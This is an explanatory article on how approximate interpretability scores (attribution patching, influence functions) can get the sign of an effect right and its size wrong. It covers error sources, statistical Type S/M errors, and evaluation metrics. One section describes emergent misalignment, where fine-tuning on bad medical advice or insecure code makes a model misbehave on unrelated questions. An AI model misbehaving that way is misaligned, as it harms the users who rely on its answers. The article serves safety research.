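# When approximate interpretability scores get the sign right and the size wrong

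## What the scores measure and how they are approximated

Interpretability is the study of how machine-learning models produce their outputs. In much of this work, researchers choose a behaviour of a language model and score each thing that might contribute to it. The score is positive if the thing increases the behaviour and negative if it decreases it. Some methods score the model's internal components, such as neurons or attention heads (small units that carry information from one position in a text to another). Others score the model's training examples.

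Researchers can measure a component's effect directly by replacing its activity and observing the output, and a training example's effect by retraining the model without it. A large model has too many components and training examples for researchers to run all these experiments, so they estimate the results from derivatives. Their claims about the model, including its safety, then depend on how well the estimates match what the experiments would show. An estimate can have the right sign but a badly wrong size, which invalidates some claims but not others.

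### A head that helps to finish a sentence

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses a sentence-completion task as an example. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct continuation is "John". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They measure the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John".

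Does a particular attention head help the model pick the right name? Activation patching tests this by transplant. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the head's output each time, then runs the corrupted prompt once more with the head's clean output in place of its own. Write a for the head's output on the corrupted prompt, a + δ for its output on the clean one, and M for the logit difference as a function of this one output, with the later layers free to react. Then

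exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a).

If the logit difference rises, the head's clean output moves the model towards "Mary".

Every such test costs one run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron positions for one prompt of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) in the language model Chinchilla 70B, and researchers usually want an average over many prompts. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. It replaces the transplant with a straight-line extrapolation:

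estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a), taken at the corrupted run, lists how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the head's output changes. Multiplying each rate by the amount the patch would change that number, then adding up the results, gives the estimate. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, yields the gradient for every component in one backward pass, so two forward passes and one backward pass cover all possible patches. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL.

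A linear estimate ignores any curvature in M. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect as the estimate plus ½ δᵀ(∇²M)δ plus a smaller remainder, where ∇²M is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In an invented example, the logit difference is 3t − 2t² as t goes from 0 (the head's corrupted output) to 1 (its clean output). The slope at t = 0 is 3, so attribution patching predicts that patching in the clean output will raise the logit difference by 3. The actual rise is 1, so the prediction has the right sign but is three times the true size. Patching in the corrupted output from the clean end gives a prediction with the wrong sign. The slope at t = 1 is −1 and the step is −1, so the predicted change is a rise of 1, but the logit difference falls by 1.

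### A training example that may make a model misbehave

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small specialised dataset. Some narrow datasets, such as collections of bad medical advice or insecure code, make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Concept Influence* (2026) scores and ranks the examples in such datasets by how much misbehaviour they cause, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses approximate influence functions for the same purpose. Suppose z is a dialogue from a fine-tuning set in which an assistant gives confidently wrong medical advice, and f is the log-probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to a fixed harmful reply to an unrelated question. The question is whether training on z raises f.

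The direct experiment is to train again without z. If θ stands for the model's parameters after training on everything, and θ₋z for the parameters after training on everything but z, then

leave-one-out effect = f(θ₋z) − f(θ).

For a dataset of n examples this takes n + 1 trainings. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to deep learning an older statistical shortcut. Give z a little extra weight ε in the training objective, and ask how fast the best parameters move as ε grows from zero. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, state the result for any measurable quantity f:

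influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z, the penalty that training tries to reduce, and H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. Removing z means setting ε = −1/n, so multiplying the influence by −1/n estimates the leave-one-out effect.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) gives the direction in which z pulls the parameters. The inverse matrix converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and ∇f(θ) converts the parameter change into a change in behaviour.

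The inverse converts a pull on the parameters into the distance they move. At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples balance and the loss is at a minimum. Extra weight on z upsets this balance, and the parameters move until the combined resistance of the other examples cancels the extra pull. Near the minimum, that resistance equals curvature times distance, so the distance equals the pull divided by the curvature. With many parameters, dividing by the curvature means multiplying by H⁻¹. Koh and Liang likewise describe the inverse matrix as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The same pull moves the parameters farther in directions with less curvature. For example, a pull of 1 moves them by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, and by 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01.

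Large networks have so many parameters that changing them in some directions leaves the training loss unchanged. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the division is undefined. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes this problem with the classical formula when the matrix is singular. Developers also stop training before the parameters reach a minimum of the loss, where the curvature in some directions can be negative, as on the top of a ridge. Dividing a pull by a negative curvature gives a movement in the wrong direction.

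Researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which is based on a linear approximation of the network's outputs as a function of its parameters and includes only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) notes that for these losses G equals the Fisher information matrix, a name also used in this literature. Researchers also apply damping, which adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry so that the curvature is at least λ in every direction and the inverse always exists. In the example above, λ = 0.1 leaves the movement in the steep direction almost unchanged, at 0.099, and cuts the movement in the flat direction from 100 to about 9. Because a score sums positive and negative terms over many such directions, the choice of λ can change more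 than the score's scale.

The two changes were introduced to fix numerical problems, but they also change what the score measures. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the damped Gauss-Newton score describes the response to a modified form of training. The model learns from z while one penalty keeps its outputs on the training data near their old values and another, with strength λ, keeps its parameters near theirs. The researchers call this the proximal Bregman response function. A score can match it perfectly and still miss the leave-one-out effect, because real retraining includes neither penalty.

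### Sign conventions

The same training example can have a positive score in one paper and a negative score in another, as Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) remark in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. For training data, the sign depends on whether the researcher adds weight to the example or removes it, and on whether the measured quantity is a loss or something that rises when the loss falls. Loss on a text is the negative of its log-probability, so switching between them flips every sign. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, subtract the loss with the example from the loss without it, and call examples with positive influence proponents and those with negative influence opponents. *RelatIF* (2020) adds weight, as Koh and Liang do, but puts a minus sign in front of the result.

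Suppose that the bad-advice dialogue really does make the harmful reply more likely. Its score then comes out as follows.

| Convention | Change to the training set | Quantity reported | Score of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | more weight | change in loss | negative |
| *RelatIF* | more weight | minus the change in loss | positive |
| Ye and colleagues | removal | change in loss | positive |
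| Hammoudeh and Lowd | removal | change in loss | positive |
| Grosse and colleagues, with f as log-probability | more weight | change in f | positive |

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the common reading of the first row, in which a positive score marks a training example as harmful and a negative score marks it as helpful. These terms can mislead because they refer only to the prediction of the test text. If the test text shows misbehaviour, a training example that promotes the misbehaviour is called "helpful".

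The sign of a component's score depends on which run receives the transplanted activity. Nanda's example puts clean activity into the corrupted run (denoising), and a head that supports "Mary" scores above zero. Kramár and colleagues and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead put corrupted activity into the clean run (noising). Patching the same head would then lower the logit difference, so the head would score below zero.

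Denoising and noising results can differ by more than their sign, however. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with logic gates. If the model needs both head A and head B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but corrupting A alone has no effect. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, so two researchers can disagree about a head without either having made a mistake.

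The sign of a score also depends on the output measure. A head that raises the logits of both names, but John's more, lowers the logit difference (Mary minus John), yet it may still raise the log-probability of "Mary" by making words other than the two names less likely. Some scores have no sign to interpret because they are absolute values. Kramár and colleagues use these to find components that matter in either direction.

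### Sign, order, magnitude and bound

Even after the conventions are fixed, a score can be right in some respects and wrong in others. A claim about sign gives only the direction of an effect, as in "this head pushes the model towards Mary." A claim about order ranks effects, as in "this dialogue raises the probability of the harmful reply more than any other in the fine-tuning set." A claim about magnitude gives the size of an effect on a stated scale, as in "removing this dialogue would lower the log-probability of the harmful reply by 0.3." A bound gives a limit on the size of an effect, as in "no head outside this list changes the logit difference by more than 0.1."

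If the magnitudes are correct, the other three are too, but getting one of those three right guarantees almost nothing about the rest. Multiplying every score by ten preserves all signs and ranks but makes every size wrong. Adding the same constant to every score preserves the order but may flip some signs. Correct signs don't determine rank. "Order" is also ambiguous, because scores can be sorted from most positive to most negative or by absolute size. A head that works strongly against the right answer is at the bottom of the first list and near the top of the second.

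Many uses of these scores don't depend on their magnitude. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, for instance by taking the highest-scoring components and checking them with real patches, which depends only on the order of the scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish influence rankings from influence values. Ye and colleagues drop the factor 1/n from their formula, which leaves relative influence unchanged, and define an estimator's error as the probability that it gets the sign wrong. Statisticians call a wrong sign in a selected estimate a Type S error and an exaggerated size a Type M error.

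Magnitude also depends on units. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. A statement such as "this head accounts for half of the behaviour" therefore has no meaning without a stated scale.

Bounds are the easiest of the four to get wrong. An approximate score can be near zero where the exact effect is large, because the gradient vanishes where M is flat, however much M changes elsewhere. A long tail of scores near zero therefore doesn't show that nothing else matters. Bounding the effect also requires a bound on the estimate's error, but the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. An estimate known never to be smaller than the true size would support an upper bound even if it were usually ten times too large.

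### Where the errors come from

Both families of scores rely on linearisation. Attribution patching measures the slope at one point and extrapolates it over the whole distance δ. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that whether this step is adequate is still an open problem. Influence functions linearise twice, first from the example's weight to the parameters and then from the parameters to the behaviour. The change in weight, 1/n, is tiny for a single example in a large dataset, but the total change is no longer tiny when researchers add up scores to predict the effect of deleting a tenth of the data.

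Simplified curvature is a problem only for influence functions. The curvature matrix has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a model with billions of parameters it is too large to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore assume a simpler structure, in addition to using damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix. The most common choice, Kronecker-factored curvature, ignores interactions between layers and factors each layer's block into two small matrices. Every simplification changes the estimate of how far the parameters move for a given gradient.

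Even a perfect estimate describes only the inputs used to compute it. A head may raise the logit difference by 1 on one pair of prompts and lower it by 1 on another, so that its average effect is 0 and its average absolute effect is 1. A reader who mistakes one average for the other can misjudge the head. A score from a single pair also reflects incidental features of the prompts. For example, "John" is a more common word than "Mary", and Nanda recommends running each pair in both directions to cancel the model's fixed preference for the more common name. Scores for training data also depend on the inputs, since a training example may make one harmful reply more likely and have no effect on another.

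The last source of error is randomness in the exact effect itself. Patching the same head on the same prompts gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding. But retraining uses random starting parameters and a random order of examples, so two models trained on identical data can differ in f by more than the removal of one dialogue would change it. The leave-one-out effect is then an average over possible trainings, and a single retraining gives a noisy estimate of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of trainings must grow at least in proportion to 1/σ² to estimate this average with a standard deviation of σ, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many models.

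## Measuring errors of sign and errors of size

An approximate score has the wrong sign when it and the exact effect lie on opposite sides of zero. The error is then the sum of their absolute values, so it is at least as large as each of them. A researcher who can show that the error is smaller than at least one of them has shown that the sign is right. Comparing the error with the score is more practical, because the researcher already has the score but would need to run the experiment to learn the exact effect.

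For the invented head with the logit difference 3t − 2t², attribution patching is off by 2 from either end. From the corrupted end, the error is smaller than the estimate of 3, so the sign is right. From the clean end, the estimate is −1 and the exact effect is 1, so the error is larger than either in magnitude and the sign is wrong.

Suppose that a head's exact effect is 1 and a researcher claims only that the head pushes the model towards "Mary". Any estimate above 0 supports the claim, even if it is almost 100% too low or many times too high. If the researcher also wants to report the size of the effect to within 10%, the estimate must be between 0.9 and 1.1.

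The smaller the effect, the smaller the error needed to reverse its sign. An error of 0.2 can't reverse the sign of an effect of 1 but can reverse that of an effect of 0.1, so wrong signs occur mostly among components with small effects. Whether a component's sign is reliable depends on the ratio of the error to the estimate, which Zhang and Wang's reliability score approximates from second derivatives.

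*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared the signs of attribution scores in language models with those of the matching patch effects. The signs agreed in 73 of 82 cases, or 89%, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%. Because 55 of the effects were negative and 27 positive, always guessing "negative" would have been right 67% of the time. The scores did much better than that, and the published rates imply that they had the correct sign for 48 of the 55 negative effects and 25 of the 27 positive ones. But the researchers turned to signs only after a test of the mean effect had failed, and they warn that this changed the question. The 89% is therefore better treated as evidence for a hypothesis about signs than as a settled accuracy rate.

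A similar condition applies to correcting a score. Zhang and colleagues prove that a correction brings an average score closer to the exact average only if it has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the error. If the average score is 3 and the exact average is 1, a correction of −1 reduces the error from 2 to 1, while a correction of −5 increases it to 3.

### Type S and Type M errors

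Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, asked how much a reader can trust the sign and size of a statistically significant estimate. They wrote mainly for psychologists, who often study small effects with small, noisy samples. The standard error describes how much an estimate varies by chance. Under the usual 5% threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

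Gelman and Carlin imagine many repetitions of the same study and compute three quantities. Power is the probability that an estimate passes the threshold. The Type S error rate is the share of passing estimates that have the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M error, is the average size of the passing estimates divided by the true size.

All three follow from the normal curve. Measure everything in standard errors, let the true effect be θ > 0, and let each estimate be θ + Z, where Z is noise with a standard normal distribution. Write Φ(k) for the probability that Z falls below k, and φ(k) for the height of the curve at k. An estimate passes with the right sign if Z is above 1.96 − θ, and with the wrong sign if Z is below −1.96 − θ. The probabilities of these two events are

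R = Φ(θ − 1.96) and W = Φ(−θ − 1.96).

The power is therefore R + W, and the Type S error rate is W / (R + W).

The exaggeration ratio requires the average of |θ + Z| over the passing estimates. The area under zφ(z) to the right of a point k equals φ(k), so estimates with the right sign contribute θR + φ(1.96 − θ) and those with the wrong sign contribute φ(1.96 + θ) − θW. Adding these and dividing by the power and by θ gives

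exaggeration ratio = [θ(R − W) + φ(1.96 − θ) + φ(1.96 + θ)] / [θ(R + W)].

Gelman and Carlin had computed this ratio by simulation. *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing* (Lu, Qiu and Deng, 2019) gives a closed form for it.

If the true effect is half a standard error, about 790 of 10,000 repetitions produce an estimate that passes, and about 70 of those estimates have the wrong sign. The power is therefore 8% and the Type S error rate is 9%. Every passing estimate is larger than 1.96 standard errors in absolute value, which is almost four times the true effect. The average size of the passing estimates is 2.4 standard errors, so the exaggeration ratio is 4.8.

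With a true effect of two standard errors, the threshold is almost equal to the true value, and about half of the estimates pass. A wrong sign now requires noise of nearly four standard errors in the wrong direction, which happens in about 7 of every 100,000 passing estimates. The sizes are still inflated because the threshold discards nearly every estimate below the true value and keeps those above it. The passing estimates average 2.8 standard errors, or 1.4 times the true effect.

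| True effect, in standard errors | Power | Type S error rate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.007% | 1.4 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.0001% | 1.1 |

As power falls, selection thus distorts sizes well before signs, with size errors becoming a problem below about 50% power and sign errors below about 10%, according to Gelman and Carlin. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that the exaggeration ratio always exceeds 1 and falls as power rises. They also prove that it grows as the threshold becomes stricter, so a researcher who raises the threshold out of caution makes the surviving estimates more exaggerated.

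Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average. If it were 0.3 points, they would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and overstate the difference about 25-fold on average.

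### Selecting the top-scoring components

Interpretability researchers rarely test attribution scores for significance, but they do filter them. For example, they might keep the ten highest-scoring heads for closer study. A head can make the top ten because its exact effect is large or because an error pushes its score up, so the selected heads tend to have upward errors. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes exaggeration to this selective attention to a subset of results, not to sampling or significance tests as such. In machine learning, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) computed Type S and Type M errors for comparisons of two classifiers' accuracy. Both errors grow when the test set is small or the accuracies are close.

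To see what the filter does to attribution scores, suppose that the exact effects of a model's heads are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and that each score adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Here van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinkage, which multiplies each score by τ²/(τ² + σ²). If errors are typically as large as effects, the factor is one half, so a head with a score of 3τ has an expected exact effect of only 1.5τ, but its score has less than a 2% chance of having the wrong sign. If errors are a third as large as effects, the factor is 0.9. Under these assumptions, shrinkage corrects the selected scores on average, however strict the selection is.

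Gelman and Carlin's formulas often won't apply to approximate interpretability scores, because approximation error is mostly systematic. The formulas describe an estimate that is right on average and misses by a different amount each time, whereas attribution patching makes the same error every time it is run on the same pair of prompts. Suppose a head's effect follows 3t − 2t² on every pair, where t runs from 0 (no patch) to 1 (full patch). The method then triples the effect on every pair, and the average over a thousand pairs is still three times too large. Adding prompts reduces only the uncertainty from variation across inputs.

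Scores for training data contain both kinds of error. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes several sources of randomness in these scores, such as which trained model a researcher uses. Averaging the scores from several independent runs reduces this noise. The average approaches the method's expected prediction, which can differ from the expected result of retraining.

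*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) separates the errors of one such method, TRAK. TRAK linearises the model, approximates the removal of an example and compresses gradients by projecting them onto fewer dimensions. The approximate removal adds negligible error. Linearisation adds a substantial error, yet the scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Too few projections can destroy even that distinction. Adding projections doesn't remove the linearisation error. The formal results apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't establish whether the same holds for larger networks.

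Systematic errors also break the rule that selecting the top scores exaggerates effects. An approximation that halves every effect makes even the top scores too small. If an approximation's errors are largest for one type of component, that type may fill the top of the list, and its scores may be exaggerated far more than the normal model predicts.

When patching takes little compute, a researcher can patch the ten selected heads and report the measured effects, which have no approximation error, instead of the scores. However, these measurements provide little information about the heads further down the list. Zhang and colleagues point out that errors measured on chosen components estimate the average error for those components, not for all components. Estimating how often the scores of ordinary heads have the wrong sign requires patching a random sample of heads.

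### The dispute over the two errors

Statisticians and psychologists disagree about whether Type S and Type M errors are worth computing. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), the psychologist Lakens and colleagues argue that these quantities don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, although they have some value for teaching. They object partly because the calculation requires assuming a true effect. A sceptic can always assume a smaller effect and get an alarming error rate, and the data can hardly ever prove the sceptic wrong. The Type S error rate also gives little warning of low power, since even at a very poor power of 33%, only about 0.1% of significant results have the wrong sign.

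Lakens and colleagues object to the exaggeration ratio because readers misuse it. The ratio describes the average over many hypothetical studies, but some researchers have divided a single published estimate by it, which corrects large estimates too much and small ones too little. Lakens and colleagues prefer estimates adjusted for selection bias, or a statement of the smallest effect that could have reached significance.

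They recommend replacing the Type S error with a test against a minimum effect. The researcher names the smallest effect that would matter and checks whether the data rule out everything below it. Riesthuis and Cribbie observe in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant* that the usefulness of such a test depends largely on how the researcher justifies that smallest effect.

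Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) adds that ordinary power analysis already controls sign errors, since Gelman and Carlin's figures show that they are practically impossible at 50% power. This is correct for signs, but significant estimates at that power are still about 40% too large on average, so the argument doesn't make the exaggeration ratio redundant.

Gelman had already expressed reservations in a 2016 blog post, where he recommended the tools to others but said that he would not typically use them himself, because they presuppose that researchers summarise their data by statistical significance, a practice he rejects. When he later called their value mainly rhetorical, Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, took this as a possible retreat. In a reply that Lakens added to the post, Gelman says that "rhetorical" was a poor choice of word and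 that he and Carlin still recommend using both errors regularly. He also reports work on extending them to estimates that have not been filtered by a significance test, which would bring them closer to attribution.

The objection about assumed effects is much weaker for model components, because an interpretability researcher can measure a head's true effect by patching it instead of guessing. In a random sample of heads, the researcher can count the wrong signs among the high scores and compare the average score with the average exact effect. The objection still holds for training data, where measuring each exact effect takes many retrainings.

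The minimum-effect test also applies here, and it extends the sign condition. If an estimate has size y and its error is at most b, where b is smaller than y, the exact effect has the same sign as the estimate and a size of at least y − b. For example, if a head's estimated effect is 3 and the error is at most 2, its exact effect is at least 1. A researcher who regards 0.5 as the smallest effect worth reporting can then report the head, even though the estimate may be as much as three times the exact effect.

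### What correlations can detect

Most evaluations of approximate scores report their correlation with exact effects. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of values follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. An invented example shows what each measure leaves out. Five heads have exact effects of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Scores for the five heads | Spearman correlation | Correct signs | Mean absolute error |
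|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted up: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Ten times too large: −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 1.62 |
| Scrambled: −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 of 5 | 0.12 |
| Reversed: 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | −1 | 0 of 5 | 0.36 |

The shifted scores have a perfect correlation even though three of their signs are wrong. Pearson correlation is also 1 in the first two rows, because neither a constant shift nor a positive rescaling moves points off a straight line. Spearman correlation is even more permissive. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation and so can't show whether predicted changes have the correct magnitude.

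*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, accordingly lists mean absolute error separately from correlation. Mean absolute error doesn't test signs either. In the table, the reversed scores have a smaller mean error than the scores that are ten times too large, although the latter get every sign right. Researchers can easily count the correct signs as well, and the count is informative if they also report how many effects are positive and how many are close to zero.

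Some evaluations discard the signs before comparing scores. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that rate another model's answers), correlates the absolute value of each component's attribution with the absolute value of its patching effect. The reversed scores in the table would pass this test perfectly. The library's attributions measure direct contributions to the final reward, so a mismatch with patching can come from measuring a different quantity as well as from error. The result can also depend heavily on which correlation is used. For one reward model, the Pearson correlation over 64 components was 0.42 and highly significant, while the Spearman correlation was 0.125 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, a gap that a single extreme component can produce.

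The standard test for training-data attribution scores is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrains the model on each. For a given test example, the attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the training examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the outputs of the retrained models, averaged over test examples.

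Because the subsets are equally large, the LDS can't detect a constant added to every score. In the image experiments of Vary and colleagues, each subset holds 25,000 of the 50,000 training images. Adding 0.01 to every image's score would raise every prediction by exactly 250 and leave their ranking unchanged, even if many scores turned from negative to positive. A high LDS is therefore good evidence that a method can predict which of two equally large training sets would give the higher output, but it doesn't guarantee that a training example with a positive score has a positive effect.

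A low LDS can mislead too. Retraining is random, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero. In the Pearson version, Vary and colleagues show that

observed correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the variance due to retraining noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate a typical λ of 3.43 for their image classifier and 0.19 for a text classifier. With five retrainings per subset, a flawless method would reach about 0.77 on the images and 0.98 on the text. With one, it would reach only 0.48 on the images. *TRAK* (2023), in which Park and colleagues introduced the LDS, likewise reports lower values where it trained a single model per subset. Comparing a method's LDS across datasets without a noise correction therefore partly compares the datasets.

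Using few subsets biases the expected score for each test example, so averaging over examples doesn't remove the bias. Vary and colleagues correct for it, and on the image data their correction is as accurate with 32 subsets as the usual formula is with 96.

The LDS also penalises any interaction between training examples, since it adds up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* compares it with the rank correlation of direct predictions from datamodels, which are models fitted to predict the result of training on a given subset. One datamodel's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the retraining results, but the individual scores derived from it had an LDS of 0.39. Reducing the datamodel to one score for each part of the data lost much of what it had learned about groups.

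### Deletion and retraining tests

Other evaluations delete the parts with the highest scores and observe the effect. Researchers developed many of these tests for image classifiers, where an attribution method scores each pixel. A deletion test blacks out pixels from the highest score to the lowest and tracks the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly if the scores are good. An insertion test restores pixels in the same order.

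These tests use only the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, prove that adding a constant to every score leaves the results of four common tests unchanged. At each step, their alternative compares the share of the total score used so far with the share of the classifier's response, and subtracts a penalty where the two differ. On a picture of a warplane, a standard insertion test rated a noisy attribution map above a cleaner one, 0.992 to 0.975. With the penalty, the cleaner map scored higher, 0.908 to 0.809. The new test still checks only relative magnitudes, since multiplying all scores by ten leaves every share unchanged. It also computes the shares from absolute values.

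The counterpart for training data is the brittleness test, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes as counting how many of the most influential examples a researcher must remove to flip a prediction. A flip shows that the removed examples together supported the original prediction, unless it is an accident of retraining. Some of those examples may still have opposed the prediction, and the test gives no information about examples with negative scores.

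Deleting pixels creates images unlike those in the classifier's training data, so its confidence may fall for that reason alone. The remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, addresses this by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from every image in the dataset and retraining the classifier. High accuracy after retraining counts against the attribution method. Under ROAR, many popular methods did no better than random deletion.

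Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of this result to a mishandling of signs. Deleting pixels in order from highest score to lowest leaves the strongly negative ones until last, and these often carry a lot of information. A pixel can raise the classifier's raw score for "kite" but raise the scores for other classes more, which lowers the probability of "kite" and gives the pixel a negative attribution. The retrained classifier learns to recognise kites from such pixels, and its accuracy makes a sound attribution method look poor.

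Cai and colleagues consider two remedies: deleting pixels by absolute score, so that strong negative pixels go early, or keeping the highest-scoring pixels, deleting the rest and testing the retrained classifier. In their small experiments, all three attribution methods scored below random deletion on ROAR when 90% of the pixels were deleted. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring pixels, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, came first on all three datasets. They had expected this ranking on theoretical grounds and count it in favour of the new test, but agreement with known exact effects would be stronger support.

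In the revised tests, integrated gradients unexpectedly performed hardly better than chance on SwinT, a large image classifier. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes: long stretches of the path where the gradient is nearly flat, and contributions that cancel. They illustrate the second with the function (x₁ − x₂)². Integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero between the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), even though changing either input alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.

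## When attribution patching gets the sign wrong

Attribution patching gets the sign wrong when the output starts to move in one direction but ends up on the other side of its starting value. Whether this happens depends on how much the output curves over the length of the patch.

### How curvature reverses a sign

Let g(t) = M(a + tδ) be the output after a fraction t of the patch. The exact effect is g(1) − g(0), and attribution patching estimates it by the initial slope, g′(0). The slope changes along the way at the rate g″(t), and each change affects the output over the remaining distance, 1 − t. Adding up these contributions gives

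exact effect = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) g″(t) dt.

If the curvature g″ kept its initial value, the integral would be half that value. The initial curvature is δᵀ(∇²M)δ, where ∇²M is again the matrix of second derivatives, so

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀ(∇²M)δ + Φ.

The remainder Φ comes from changes in the curvature during the patch. Zhang and Wang show that if ∇²M changes by at most L per unit of distance, then |Φ| ≤ L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the patch. Halving the patch halves the estimate, but it divides the second-order term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the estimate usually has the right sign when the patch is short.

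A simple example is M(a) = a − a², with a patch that moves a from 0 to a positive value d. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is d, while the exact effect is d − d². At d = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 and the exact effect is 0.25, so the estimate has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be. At d = 1.5, the estimate is 1.5 and the exact effect is −0.75, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The reliability score divides the size of the second-order term, −d², by the size of the estimate, which gives d²/d = d, and the estimate has the wrong sign whenever this score is above 1.

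The same arithmetic applies to any component whose remainder is negligible. The second-order term can oppose the estimate, as here, or add to it.

| Reliability score | Exact effect if the term opposes the estimate | Exact effect if it adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 × estimate | 1.1 × estimate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × estimate | 1.5 × estimate |
| 1 | 0 | 2 × estimate |
| 1.5 | −0.5 × estimate | 2.5 × estimate |

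A reliability score safely below 1 is enough to get the sign right, but a size accurate to about 10% requires a score near 0.1. The sign can still be right when the score is above 1, because an error in the same direction as the estimate never flips it. For M(a) = a + a² and d = 1.5, the reliability score is again 1.5, but the estimate of 1.5 and the exact effect of 3.75 are both positive. The reliability score is an absolute value, so a researcher has to check the sign of the second-order term to see whether the error is in the same direction as the estimate.

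The margin below 1 allows for the remainder. Zhang and Wang prove that the error, as a share of the estimate, is at most (1 + α) times the reliability score, where α is the largest possible remainder divided by the size of the second-order term. If α is 0.5, the sign is certain only for scores below about 0.67. The reliability score cannot detect a sign error where the curvature starts at zero. For example, M(a) = a − a³ has no curvature at 0, so the score is 0 for every patch from that point, but the true effect also changes sign at d = 1.

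To check the bound on the remainder, Zhang and Wang estimated L by measuring curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The failures in GPT-2 Small clustered in the first layer, where the curvature changed fastest. A low reliability score is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the sign is right.

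### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Two years earlier, Kramár and colleagues had described two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component a score near zero. They were looking for components that the method overlooks, but the same situations can also reverse signs, because a tiny error can push a near-zero score across zero.

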